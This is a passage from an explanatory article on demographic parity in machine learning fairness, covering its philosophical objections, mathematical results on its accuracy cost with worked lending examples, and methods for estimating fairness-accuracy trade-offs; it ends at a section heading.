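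Prejudice can also enter the data before any official makes a decision. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to assess reports of child abuse. Callers to the county's hotline report non-white families much more often than white ones, and reported families then come under closer scrutiny, which makes further reports more likely.

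Auditors and researchers sometimes rely on parity because they don't know the true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues mention two such cases, a Dutch audit of checks on student grants and a study of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system.

Foulds and Pan argue that a fair way to allocate loans may depart from even a perfect prediction of who will repay. Only accuracy matters for the prediction, but the decision also distributes something valuable. They give the example of a parent with one toy and two children who behave about equally well. Most parents would let the children take turns instead of giving the toy to the slightly better behaved one. Similarly, a university may not want its admissions to follow a model that predicts grades accurately partly because it picks up the effects of poverty and discrimination on students' schooling.

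### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, traced much of the disagreement to what people assume about the data. A lender wants to judge applicants by their ability to repay, which it can't observe, so it looks at their credit history instead. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that credit histories reflect ability about equally well in every group, so a difference in the records is a real difference in ability. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have the same ability, so any difference in the records comes from the way ability is measured.

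The choice matters for the lender in the first section, whose records show that 50% of group 1 and 30% of the 400 people in group 2 would repay. Suppose bank staff let people in group 1 pay late but recorded a default when people in group 2 did the same, and the true repayment rate is 50% in both groups. A lender that follows the records will then refuse 80 good borrowers in group 2, and parity at 50% gives it a reason to look for them. If the records are accurate, parity at 50% means lending to 80 people who will default. The records are identical in both cases, so analyzing them can't show which assumption is right.

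*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) adds a case between the two. Women may repay less often because more of them are single parents. The records are then accurate, and women as a group are less able to repay, although they were born with the same potential as men. Whether this calls for parity depends on one's theory of justice. Luck egalitarians, who think that people should not be worse off because of things they aren't responsible for, would object to most such differences. Others see no injustice in some of them, for example when children do better at school because parents in their culture read them more bedtime stories.

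This suggests a simple rule: enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either biased measurement or injustice has made them look unequal. Hertweck and colleagues tested the rule on invented cases and found that it sometimes requires parity when it shouldn't and sometimes fails to require it when it should. In one case, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in the "green" group to live near polluting factories, and more of their children are born with a severe disease as a result. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disease but causes migraines. To add numbers to the example, suppose that the disease threatens 20 of 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 of 1,000 "orange" ones, and that a perfect test identifies them all. Parity would mean treating ten more orange pregnancies that don't need it, leaving ten green children ill, or some mixture of the two. Each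 option harms somebody and helps nobody, even though the difference between the groups is unjust.

In the other case, drones rescue people from a flood. They save more lives in the crowded city, where most of the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. If the operators maximise the number of rescues, an orange resident may be ten times as likely to survive as a green one. No injustice put the green group in the suburbs and no measurements are wrong, but Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for more equal chances, balanced against the number of lives saved. They admit that this example is less conclusive, and a reader who wants to save as many people as possible will reject it. The medical case is harder to reject because the treatment hurts people who don't need it, and a loan may likewise hurt a borrower who can't repay it. Judging whether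 parity is fair therefore requires asking who would be better off under it, as well as why the groups differ.

### Selecting the wrong people

Parity restricts how many people a firm selects from each group, but not which ones. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group are qualified. It hires the 50 qualified people in group 1 and picks 50 people from group 2 at random, of whom about 25 are qualified. The selection rates are equal, yet about 25 qualified people in group 2 have lost a job to somebody unqualified. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that this can happen without bad intent if the firm has little training data on one group.

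Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a firm picks unqualified people from the protected group so that it can point to their failures later. They also mention firms that invited enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors who would count their interviews, but took less care to find the best ones.

These examples prove that parity isn't sufficient for fairness, but not that it is unnecessary, and Foulds and Pan note that every measure of fairness permits some abuses. A firm that wants good employees also has no reason to choose at random if it can tell who is qualified. The most accurate way to satisfy parity is to rank the applicants within each group and take the best from each, which means using group membership to set the thresholds.

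Dwork and colleagues proposed a more formal remedy. Their method matches members of the protected group with members of the other group who are as similar to them as parity allows, and gives the matched people similar chances. In the hiring example, it would match qualified people with qualified people, so the firm would hire all 50 in each group. But the method needs a measure of how similar any two applicants are, and Hardt and colleagues doubt that a suitable one is easy to find. Their own alternative, equal opportunity, would also expose the random hiring, since the firm hires 100% of the qualified people in one group and about 50% in the other. But an auditor can only see this by finding out which rejected applicants were qualified.

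### Ruling out the perfect predictor

The lender's perfect predictor violates parity because the base rates differ. The smallest change that would achieve parity is to approve 80 people in group 2 who will default. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, because its decisions match what happens. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the more extreme example of a model that predicts physical strength. If the model had to classify men and women as strong at the same rate, it might be too inaccurate to use.

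This and the random hiring are why *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes parity as both too weak and too strong. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two standard objections, that parity isn't meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency.

Foulds and Pan agree that strict parity usually costs accuracy, but they regard this as intentional. People who impose parity generally believe that the data contain unfair patterns, which a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce. Foulds and Pan illustrate this with a race from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson. A runner with shackled legs has covered 10 yards when the other runner has covered 50. If the judges merely remove the shackles, he is still 40 yards behind, and a perfect classifier would correctly predict that he will lose.

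This reply is convincing when the outcome is a panel's opinion of an applicant, because the panel may be wrong, but less so when the outcome is physical strength or whether people repaid their loans. In those cases, a supporter of parity has to argue that the facts themselves result from injustice and that this decision is a good place to make up for it. Even then, the 80 extra borrowers may be worse off after defaulting. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) accepts that further moral reasons can sometimes justify parity when base rates differ, but warns that forcing parity on a classifier with too little information can treat people unfairly. Where accuracy matters a lot, Foulds and Pan suggest reducing the gap without insisting on closing it.

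### Combinations of attributes

A classifier can satisfy parity for race and for sex while treating some combinations of the two very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine one that approves all black men and all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations are equal in size, it approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women or white men.

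Parity can also be measured for combinations of attributes, which is practical for two attributes but not for many. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so even 10,000 decisions would average fewer than ten people per combination, and chance alone would produce large gaps in selection rates. Equal opportunity has the same problem. It can hold for men and women and for black and white people while failing for black women, and it is even harder to check because only people with a positive outcome count.

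Dividing people into smaller and smaller groups eventually leaves individuals, and parity guarantees an individual very little. A woman whom a bank has wrongly refused gains nothing if it approved other women at the right rate. Charpentier notes that in law a person has the right to equal treatment as an individual, not as a member of a group.

### Levelling down

A lender can also reach parity by making the better-off group worse off. If it refuses 120 of the 300 good borrowers in group 1, it approves 30% of both groups and the gap is zero, but nobody in group 2 gains anything. Refusing everybody also makes the gap zero. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and criticise fair machine learning methods that permit it. They would rather developers raised the worse-off groups to a minimum standard.

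Foulds and Pan mention a satirical paper in which an algorithm selects old people for "mulching" into food. The algorithm selects too many white men, so its developers make it fair by having it select more women and transgender people. When being selected is harmful, a smaller gap in selection rates may just mean that more people are harmed.

These are good reasons to report both selection rates, not only their difference. A regulator could also require that the protected group's rate go up, or that no group's rate go down. The levelling-down objection has less force when the number of places is fixed, because any places one group loses go to the other. If the lender has 420 loans to give, parity means approving 42% of each group, so group 2 gets 168 loans instead of 120 and group 1 gets 252 instead of 300. People can still dispute whether this is fair, but it isn't levelling down. Equal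 opportunity has the same weakness as parity, since a lender can satisfy it by refusing good borrowers equally often in both groups.

### Groups that apply for different things

In autumn 1973, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

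Enforcing parity across a whole university can create discrimination when each department already admits men and women at equal rates. The invented university in the first section has an overall gap, although neither of its departments has one. To close the gap by admitting more women to history, the university would have to admit 40 of the 80 women who applied there (50%) but still only 4 of the 20 men (20%).

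Conditional parity avoids this, but it can hide the effect of the university's own decisions about how many places each department gets. If the departments that women prefer keep getting fewer places per applicant, only the overall gap will show it. It therefore makes sense to look at both the overall gap and the gaps within departments, and to treat the overall gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of discrimination.

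### When parity is compatible with other criteria

Several of these replies combine parity with another condition, which isn't always possible. Under equalized odds, the parity gap follows from the formula for the selection rate:

parity gap = difference in base rates × (share of positives selected − share of negatives selected)

If the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, in both groups, the groups' overall approval rates differ by 14 points. That gap is the difference in base rates (0.2) times the difference between the 80% and 10% approval rates (0.7). It can be zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate and is therefore no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues prove this and show it graphically, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports an earlier proof.

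The conflict is therefore smaller when the base rates are close, and largest when the classifier is accurate and the base rates are very different. With base rates of 30% and 28%, even a perfect predictor has a gap in selection rates of only 2 points, which many auditors would tolerate.

Parity is compatible with either half of equalized odds. Classifier C in the mortgage example combines it with equal opportunity. Bargh and colleagues add a classifier D, which approves 30% of the non-repayers in both groups and has a selection rate of 35% in both. However, it approves 80% of the young repayers and only 45% of the experienced ones, a difference that an auditor who saw only the selection rates would miss.

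An auditor can also make the reverse mistake, because a system with equal error rates may have a large parity gap. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend examining or estimating the base rates before drawing conclusions from parity. They criticise the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for recommending parity without mentioning error rates. If the base rates differ, an authority that needs both parity and equalized odds has to select people at random.

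Calibration within groups means that scores match the rate of positive outcomes in each group, so 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have a positive outcome. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate. Parity at every threshold means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average. Calibrated scores can't satisfy this when base rates differ. Approving people at random doesn't help, because 50% of those the lender approved in group 1 would repay, but only 30% of those in group 2.

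However, a calibrated score can satisfy parity at a single threshold. Suppose that half of the lender's group 1 score 0.8 and half score 0.2, while half of group 2 score 0.6 and half score 0. The average scores are 0.5 and 0.3, which match the groups' repayment rates, and a threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group. The drawback is that 80% of the approved people in group 1 will repay, but only 60% in group 2.

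### Does fairness require any of these criteria?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness doesn't require most of these conflicting criteria, whereas the usual response is to ask which one to give up. He imagines people split between two rooms, each person holding a coin with a known bias. An algorithm reads each coin's bias and predicts heads if heads is more likely than tails. It uses the best possible information and ignores the room, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to the people in either one.

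The table shows a version of the example with 20 people in each room, assuming the coins land exactly in line with their biases.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 80% for 10 people, 20% for 10 | 60% for 15 people, 20% for 5 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (heads predicted) | 50% | 75% |
| Share of heads that it predicts | 80% | 90% |
| Share of tails that it mistakes for heads | 20% | 60% |

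Although the base rates are equal, the algorithm violates parity by 25 points. It also violates equal opportunity and equalized odds, and satisfies only calibration. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People Are Not Coins* that the example is unlike most real predictions. The algorithm uses the known chance for each person's own coin, whereas a bank has to infer an applicant's chance of repaying from how similar people behaved in the past. Judging people by what others have done raises a moral question that doesn't arise for the coins, so fairness criteria that are irrelevant in Hedden's rooms may still matter for the bank.

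Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of allocating goods based on it. On this distinction, Hedden's argument is strong against parity as a test of predictions but has little bearing on allocation, because nobody in the two rooms gets anything for a prediction of heads. If that prediction earned a place on a rescue boat, the people in room A might well complain.

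### What people judge fair

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, surveyed members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants compared pairs of algorithms that predicted the risk of either crime or skin cancer. They saw the predictions and true outcomes for a few people from different groups and chose the algorithm they thought discriminated more. A program picked each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to find out which of four definitions of fairness, parity and three based on error rates, best matched that person's choices. Parity matched best in both settings, even when the researchers explained the other definitions and made them easier to compare.

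The result for skin cancer is surprising because, if one group gets the disease more often, equal prediction rates mean missed cancers or false alarms, as in the medical case of Hertweck and colleagues. Participants may have valued equal rates enough to accept these errors. They may also have relied on the difference in selection rates because it was easier to see than the difference in error rates.

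Other surveys give less support to parity. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020), 502 Mechanical Turk workers compared two models for granting bail. Each model equalised one property across racial groups and let another vary. The properties were accuracy, the false positive rate, outcomes (equalising these amounts to parity) and whether the model considered race. Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and in every trade-off a substantial minority strongly preferred the less popular side.

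In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked people online how to divide money between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Dividing it in proportion to those rates was the most popular answer overall. The question was about two individuals, not selection rates for groups, so the result doesn't directly contradict the finding of Srivastava and colleagues. But it suggests that many people want loan decisions to take the likelihood of repayment into account.

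Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people could apply parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds correctly and asked what they thought of the rules. People who understood a rule better tended to like it less, so a favourable answer may not reflect informed approval.

Developers already use such findings to justify their choice of measure. In *FARF*, Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2021) designed a classifier for data streams around cumulative parity because American user studies had found that parity fits many people's intuitions. But those studies don't show that the same people would choose parity for predicting incomes, the task used to test the classifier, or that they would want past gaps to count towards the present one.

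A survey can establish what a particular group prefers when a decision is described to them in a particular way. This is useful to an agency that needs the public to accept its system, and it can refute the claim that everyone shares a researcher's intuition. It can't establish that the preference is right, because majorities have often approved of discrimination. Mechanical Turk workers also have nothing at stake in an imaginary bail hearing, and defendants or victims of crime might answer differently.

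## Mathematical results on the accuracy cost

A lender that adopts equal selection rates usually has to change some of its decisions, which tends to make them less accurate. Theorems give the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a lender that knows every applicant's probability of repaying. In these theorems, accuracy means agreement with the recorded outcomes, so they don't show how accuracy against the true outcomes changes when the records are biased.

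### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that a classifier at parity can't be highly accurate in both groups if their base rates are far apart. Let b₁ and b₂ be the base rates and e₁ and e₂ the error rates, meaning the share of each group that the classifier gets wrong. Under exact parity,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

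To see why, start with a single group. The number of people the lender approves can differ from the number who would repay only because of mistakes. Each wrongful approval adds one to the approvals, and each wrongful refusal takes one away. With ten mistakes in a group of 100, the number of approvals is at most ten above or below the number of repayers, and closer if the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. In terms of rates,

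|selection rate − base rate| ≤ error rate

Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate, s. Each group's base rate differs from s by at most that group's error rate, e₁ or e₂. The two base rates therefore differ by at most e₁ + e₂, so the larger error rate is at least half the difference in base rates.

The lender from the earlier examples has 600 applicants in group 1, half of whom would repay, and 400 in group 2, of whom 30% would. The base rates differ by 20 points, so under parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 points, and at least one of them is 10% or more. A lender with perfect information can reach the 20-point minimum in several ways. If it approves 40% of each group, it refuses 60 good borrowers in group 1 and approves 40 bad ones in group 2, an error rate of 10% in both. If it approves 50% of each group, the error rate is 0% in group 1 and 20% in group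 2.

As Zhao and Gordon point out, the bound ignores group sizes. A small group can therefore have a high error rate with little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose group 2 had only 40 members among 1,000 applicants. Approving half of them would mean eight bad loans, an error rate of 20% in group 2, but the lender would still be right about 99.2% of all applicants.

When a classifier only approximates parity, the bound becomes weaker by the size of the remaining gap:

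e₁ + e₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂| − |parity gap|

Zhao and Gordon were mainly interested in neural networks that transform the data so that the groups look alike, then classify the result. If the transformation hides group membership completely, every classifier built on it satisfies parity and the bound applies in full. They also found that hiding group membership tends to bring the two groups' error rates closer together, provided that the outcomes aren't too noisy and the best decision rule is similar for both groups.

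Equalized odds has no such bound, since a perfect predictor satisfies it. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) therefore train networks to hide group membership separately among people with positive outcomes and people with negative ones. If this succeeds, the lower bound falls to zero, and the parity gap is no larger than the difference in base rates.

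### What parity costs a perfect predictor

Overall accuracy depends on which common selection rate the lender chooses. For a rate s between 0.3 and 0.5, a lender with perfect information makes

600 × (0.5 − s) + 400 × (s − 0.3) = 180 − 200s

mistakes. That is 120 at a rate of 30%, 96 at 42% and 80 at 50%. The cheapest way to reach parity is therefore to leave the larger group alone and approve 80 extra people in group 2 who won't repay. Accuracy falls from 100% to 92%, a cost of 8 points. Meeting the four-fifths threshold takes only 40 extra approvals, which cost 4 points.

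In general, a perfect predictor loses

accuracy cost = smaller group's share × (difference in base rates − tolerated gap)

In the version of the Adult dataset that Zhao and Gordon used, 32.7% of the people are women, and the base rates for men and women differ by 19.7 percentage points. A perfect predictor of income would therefore lose about 6.4 percentage points of accuracy at exact parity.

The accuracy loss has a similar limit when the predictor is imperfect. A lender that may use group membership can always raise or lower the smaller group's selection rate to match the other group's. Each changed decision loses at most one correct answer, so accuracy falls by at most the smaller group's share of applicants times the original parity gap. The actual loss is often far smaller because many of the changed decisions were nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

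### A separate threshold for each group

Real lenders can't be certain who will repay, so let an applicant's score η be the probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, including the applicant's group. If the score is 0.7, approving the applicant is right 70% of the time and refusing is right 30%. In general, approving an applicant instead of refusing adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Without a parity constraint, the most accurate rule is therefore to approve everyone with a score above one half.

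To find the best rule under parity, we can put a price on the gap. Suppose group 1 has the higher selection rate and the lender maximises

accuracy − t × parity gap

where t is the accuracy it would give up to reduce the gap by one unit. With N applicants, an approval changes accuracy by (2η − 1)/N. If group 1's share of the applicants is p₁, it has p₁N members, so approving one of them widens the gap by 1/(p₁N). This is worthwhile only if 2η − 1 is greater than t/p₁. Approving a member of group 2 narrows the gap by 1/(p₂N), so it is worthwhile whenever 2η − 1 is greater than −t/p₂. Solving for η gives the two thresholds:

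threshold for group 1 = 1/2 + t/(2p₁)

threshold for group 2 = 1/2 − t/(2p₂)

At t = 0, both thresholds are one half. As t rises, the thresholds move apart and the gap shrinks until it reaches zero. At that value of t, no other rule at parity can be more accurate. A more accurate rule would also have a higher value of accuracy − t × gap, but the thresholds already maximise that quantity for each applicant separately.

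The threshold moves further in the smaller group because each decision there changes the selection rate more. One approval changes the rate by a quarter of a percentage point in a group of 400 and by a sixth of a percentage point in a group of 600.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive these thresholds from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the test that detects an effect most often while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. Finding the most accurate classifier with a limited parity gap is the same kind of mathematical problem. For more than two groups, each group has its own value of t, and these values sum to zero at exact parity. If many applicants have the threshold score, the lender may have to choose among them at random.

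### An example with imperfect scores

Suppose the scores in group 1 are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 and those in group 2 between 0 and 0.6. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, the same as the base rates. A threshold of one half approves 50% of group 1 and 16.7% of group 2, a gap of 33.3 points. At other thresholds,

selection rate of group 1 = (0.9 − threshold) / 0.8

selection rate of group 2 = (0.6 − threshold) / 0.6

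Substituting the threshold formulas and setting the two rates equal gives t = 0.107. The table shows the most accurate rule for each of four gap sizes.

| Parity gap | Thresholds (group 1, group 2) | Selection rates (group 1, group 2) | Accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 points | 0.500, 0.500 | 50.0%, 16.7% | 70.7% | 0 |
| 16.7 points | 0.544, 0.433 | 44.4%, 27.8% | 70.2% | 0.4 points |
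| 10 points | 0.562, 0.407 | 42.2%, 32.2% | 69.8% | 0.9 points |
| 0 | 0.589, 0.367 | 38.9%, 38.9% | 68.9% | 1.8 points |

Closing a gap of 33 points lowers accuracy by only 1.8 points because the people affected are near the margin. About 67 people in group 1 lose their loans, of whom 54% would have repaid, so the lender makes about six fewer correct decisions. About 89 people in group 2 gain loans, of whom 43% will repay, so the lender makes another 12 fewer correct decisions. In total, 156 decisions change and 18 fewer are correct. The harm to individuals is larger than this net loss suggests, since about 36 good borrowers in group 1 no longer get a loan and about 50 people in group 2 get one that they won't repay.

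Halving the gap reduces accuracy by a quarter as much as closing it completely. Closing twice as much of the gap doubles both the number of changed decisions and the average distance of the affected scores from one half, so accuracy falls by four times as much. Here, accuracy falls by 1.0 points if the lender sets its thresholds to meet the four-fifths threshold.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the trade-off curve is always convex, so each further reduction of the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as an equal reduction before it. This is an argument for tolerating a small gap if accuracy matters a lot. But how much accuracy this preserves depends on how many applicants are borderline. A perfect predictor has no borderline applicants, so its curve is a straight line, and halving its gap loses exactly half as much accuracy as closing it.

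Divol and Gaucher (2024), reviewing earlier proofs in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, describe another way to find the same classifier. The lender replaces each applicant's score with an average of the scores at the same rank in each group, weighted by the groups' shares. The median applicant has a score of 0.5 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, so both get 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. The new scores have the same distribution in both groups and keep the order of applicants within each. A threshold of one half then approves the top 38.9% of each group, the same people as before.

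### When the cost is large, small or zero

A better predictor can face a larger cost. The table compares three lenders with the same applicants but different information.

| What the lender knows | Best accuracy | Best accuracy at parity | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the applicant's group | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| The imperfect scores above | 70.7% | 68.9% | 1.8 points |
| Who will repay | 100% | 92% | 8 points |

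The lender that knows only an applicant's group can't do better than refusing everybody, which satisfies parity, so requiring parity doesn't reduce its accuracy. That is no reason to prefer a worse predictor, because better information also raises accuracy at parity. Extra information can never lower the best accuracy achievable at parity, since a lender could ignore it.

Requiring exact parity lowers the best achievable accuracy unless a most accurate unconstrained classifier already has equal selection rates. For approximate parity, *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) states that accuracy is unaffected if that classifier's gap in selection rates is within the tolerance. Equal base rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for parity to leave accuracy unchanged. In the previous section's example of calibrated scores, the base rates differed by 20 points, but the most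 accurate threshold, one half, approved half of each group, so parity did not reduce accuracy.

Parity can also reduce accuracy when the base rates are equal. Suppose 40% of each group would repay, but the lender has useful credit histories only for group 1. Half of group 1 score 0.8 and the other half 0, while everyone in group 2 scores 0.4. The most accurate rule approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 2. Reaching parity with the least loss of accuracy means approving 200 of the 400 people in group 2 at random. Of these, 80 will repay and 120 won't, so accuracy falls by 4 points. Better information would remove this loss, because a perfect predictor would approve 40% of each group.

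These examples also show why Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't measure the accuracy cost. The bound is a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates at parity, but an unconstrained classifier's sum may already be that high or higher. With the imperfect scores, the sum is 58 points before parity and 62 after it, while the minimum is 20. Zhao and Gordon's own network for the Adult dataset had a sum of 27.5 points without any constraint, while the bound for exact parity was 19.7. The bound alone therefore doesn't show that parity would make this network less accurate.

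### When one kind of mistake is worse

Accuracy weights a bad loan and a missed good loan equally, but a lender may lose much more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan. Zeng and colleagues extend their result to this case. The thresholds then move apart from a starting point other than one half.

Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, so that it should approve only people with scores above 0.8. With the imperfect scores, it approves 75 people in group 1 and nobody in group 2, where the highest score is 0.6. To approve the top 1% of each group, it would have to lend to six people in group 1 with scores near 0.9 and four people in group 2 with scores near 0.6. If a repaid loan earns one unit, the six loans earn about 3 units and the other four lose about 4. The balance gets worse further down the ranking, so the most profitable way to satisfy parity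 is to refuse everybody. This is the levelling down that critics of parity warn about.

### When group membership may not be used

Laws often prohibit separate thresholds for different groups. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give the example of the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. A lender under such a rule may know which group each person in its training data belongs to, but must decide on new applicants using only their other features.

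The price on the gap still leads to the best rule, but the lender has to replace the applicant's group with a probability. If π is the probability that a person with these features belongs to group 1, Zeng and colleagues' result gives

threshold = 1/2 + (t/2) × (π/p₁ − (1 − π)/p₂)

The score here is the probability of repaying given only the permitted features. If the features identify the applicant as a member of group 1, π is 1 and the formula gives the earlier threshold for group 1. If they give no information about the group, π equals p₁ and the threshold stays at one half.

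A classifier that may not use group membership therefore ends up guessing it. To see how badly this can turn out, suppose the lender's only information is a credit score that equals the chance of repaying in both groups, with the same spread of scores as before. A single threshold can equalise the selection rates only by approving everybody or refusing everybody. The most accurate rule at parity, which approves 32.2% of each group, is very strange:

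| Chance of repaying | Groups with such scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above 79% | Group 1 | Approve |
| 60% to 79% | Group 1 | Refuse |
| 45% to 60% | Both | Approve |
| 10% to 45% | Both | Refuse |
| 6% to 10% | Group 2 | Approve |
| Below 6% | Group 2 | Refuse |

The rule refuses applicants with scores between 60% and 79% because their scores imply that they are in group 1, and it approves some with scores below 10% because their scores imply that they are in group 2. Accuracy falls from 70.7% to 62.2%, a loss of 8.4 points, compared with 1.8 when the lender may use the group openly. No sensible lender would adopt this rule, but a model with hundreds of features could do something similar without anyone noticing. If other features revealed the group more reliably, accuracy would fall less, but only because the model would come closer to using the group itself.

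Divol and Gaucher prove that the best predictor of a number, such as a salary, relies on a hidden estimate of the group in the same way. It can therefore change how people rank within their group and give weight to features that are irrelevant to the outcome but indicate group membership. They also show that when a lender becomes more worried about defaults, the best rule at parity approves fewer people but may approve somebody whom the more lenient rule refused. This doesn't happen with separate thresholds.

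These results weaken the case for blindness as a protection against unequal treatment, at least when the law or the lender also requires parity. A ban on using the group would still prevent a lender from openly applying two standards, which many people regard as wrong in itself. But other features can still produce two standards indirectly, and the ban can make decisions about both groups worse.

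### Estimating the trade-off from limited data

All of these calculations assume that the lender knows the true probabilities. In practice it has to estimate them, along with the thresholds, from a limited number of cases. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, study the resulting loss of accuracy. They prove a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any method and present a method that matches it up to constant factors. If the parity constraint moves the thresholds away from one half, the error in estimating them can add to the loss, depending on how large it is compared with the error in estimating the probabilities.

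When the method was applied to the Adult dataset, tightening the tolerated gap from 14 points to 12 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, and tightening it from 2 points to zero lowered it by 0.3, as expected from a convex curve. With the tolerance set to zero, the average gap was still 0.8 points. The method guarantees the chosen limit only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

Hou and Zhang's method offers a guarantee for the data a lender actually has. It adjusts the output of any existing classifier so that the measure of unfairness stays below a chosen limit with, say, 95% probability, whatever distribution the cases come from. They calculate the resulting loss of accuracy mainly for equal opportunity, although the method also covers other measures. If the classifier may not use group membership, errors in guessing it add to the loss. Under a very strict limit, the loss may stop shrinking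 and approach a constant, which makes the classifier of little use.

A related problem is to find out whether a given classifier is as accurate as it could be at its level of parity. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, estimate the whole trade-off curve for a class of models, such as neural networks of a certain design. The usual approach is to train many models, each minimising

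prediction error + λ × penalty for the parity gap

with a different weight λ. Taufiq and colleagues train a single network that takes λ as an extra input and learns to behave like the model for whichever weight the user enters. This reduces the computation at least tenfold. They then use separate data to put a confidence interval around the curve. If a classifier has a larger gap than the interval allows at its accuracy, a better one probably exists. If it falls within the interval, chance could explain the difference.

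The Compas data on defendants in Florida illustrate the need for such intervals. The same model, tested on two samples, produced visibly different curves for accuracies between 62% and 66%. Without intervals, someone comparing the curves might have concluded that one came from a worse method.

The uncertainty can easily exceed the cost that researchers want to measure. One formula that Taufiq and colleagues use, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin for accuracy of

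√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

for n test cases and a confidence level of 1 − α. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 points in either direction, more than twice the cost of 1.8 points in the lender example. Testing the classifiers with and without parity on the same people is more precise, because the two disagree about only 156 of the 1,000 applicants. Even then, the usual 95% interval for the cost would extend about 2.4 points either side of the estimate, so a test of this size couldn't reliably distinguish the cost from zero.

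Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best curve that any classifier could achieve, not only those in a certain class. They need each person's score and group, but no features and no trained classifier. They use one part of the data to calculate the groups' shares, which determine the thresholds for any value of t, and the other part to calculate the error rate and the gap at those thresholds. This doesn't require true outcomes, because approving someone with a score of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.3, and refusing them has an expected error of 0.7. The program then tries different values of t, halving the search range each time, to trace the curve towards a gap of zero.

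Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on photographs that several people had labelled, and on the Adult dataset. In each case, their estimated curve had lower error at a given gap than the classifiers they compared it with. One competing method for estimating the limit gave lower errors under parity, but it optimises a different quantity, and there is no guarantee that a classifier could reach those errors.

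The mathematical guarantee requires about 860,000 cases in the second part of the data alone to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That is over 17 times the size of the Adult dataset, but it is a worst-case figure, and the estimates varied little between runs in the experiments. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee assumes correct scores. On Adult, the scores came from a logistic regression, so the curve shows the best trade-off only if that model's probabilities are right. The method also assumes that the classifier may use group membership. Sharma and colleagues leave to future work the case where it may not.

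## Experiments on fixed datasets

To measure how a parity requirement affects a model's accuracy, researchers split a stored dataset, train the model on one part with and without the requirement, and compare the two versions on the other part. In most of the newest experiments, closing most of the parity gap lowers accuracy by between zero and about three percentage points.

Developers can enforce parity by changing the training data, the training process or a finished model's decisions. Angelozzi and Arcolezi explain these three approaches in *Where to Intervene?* (2026).

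### Changing the training data

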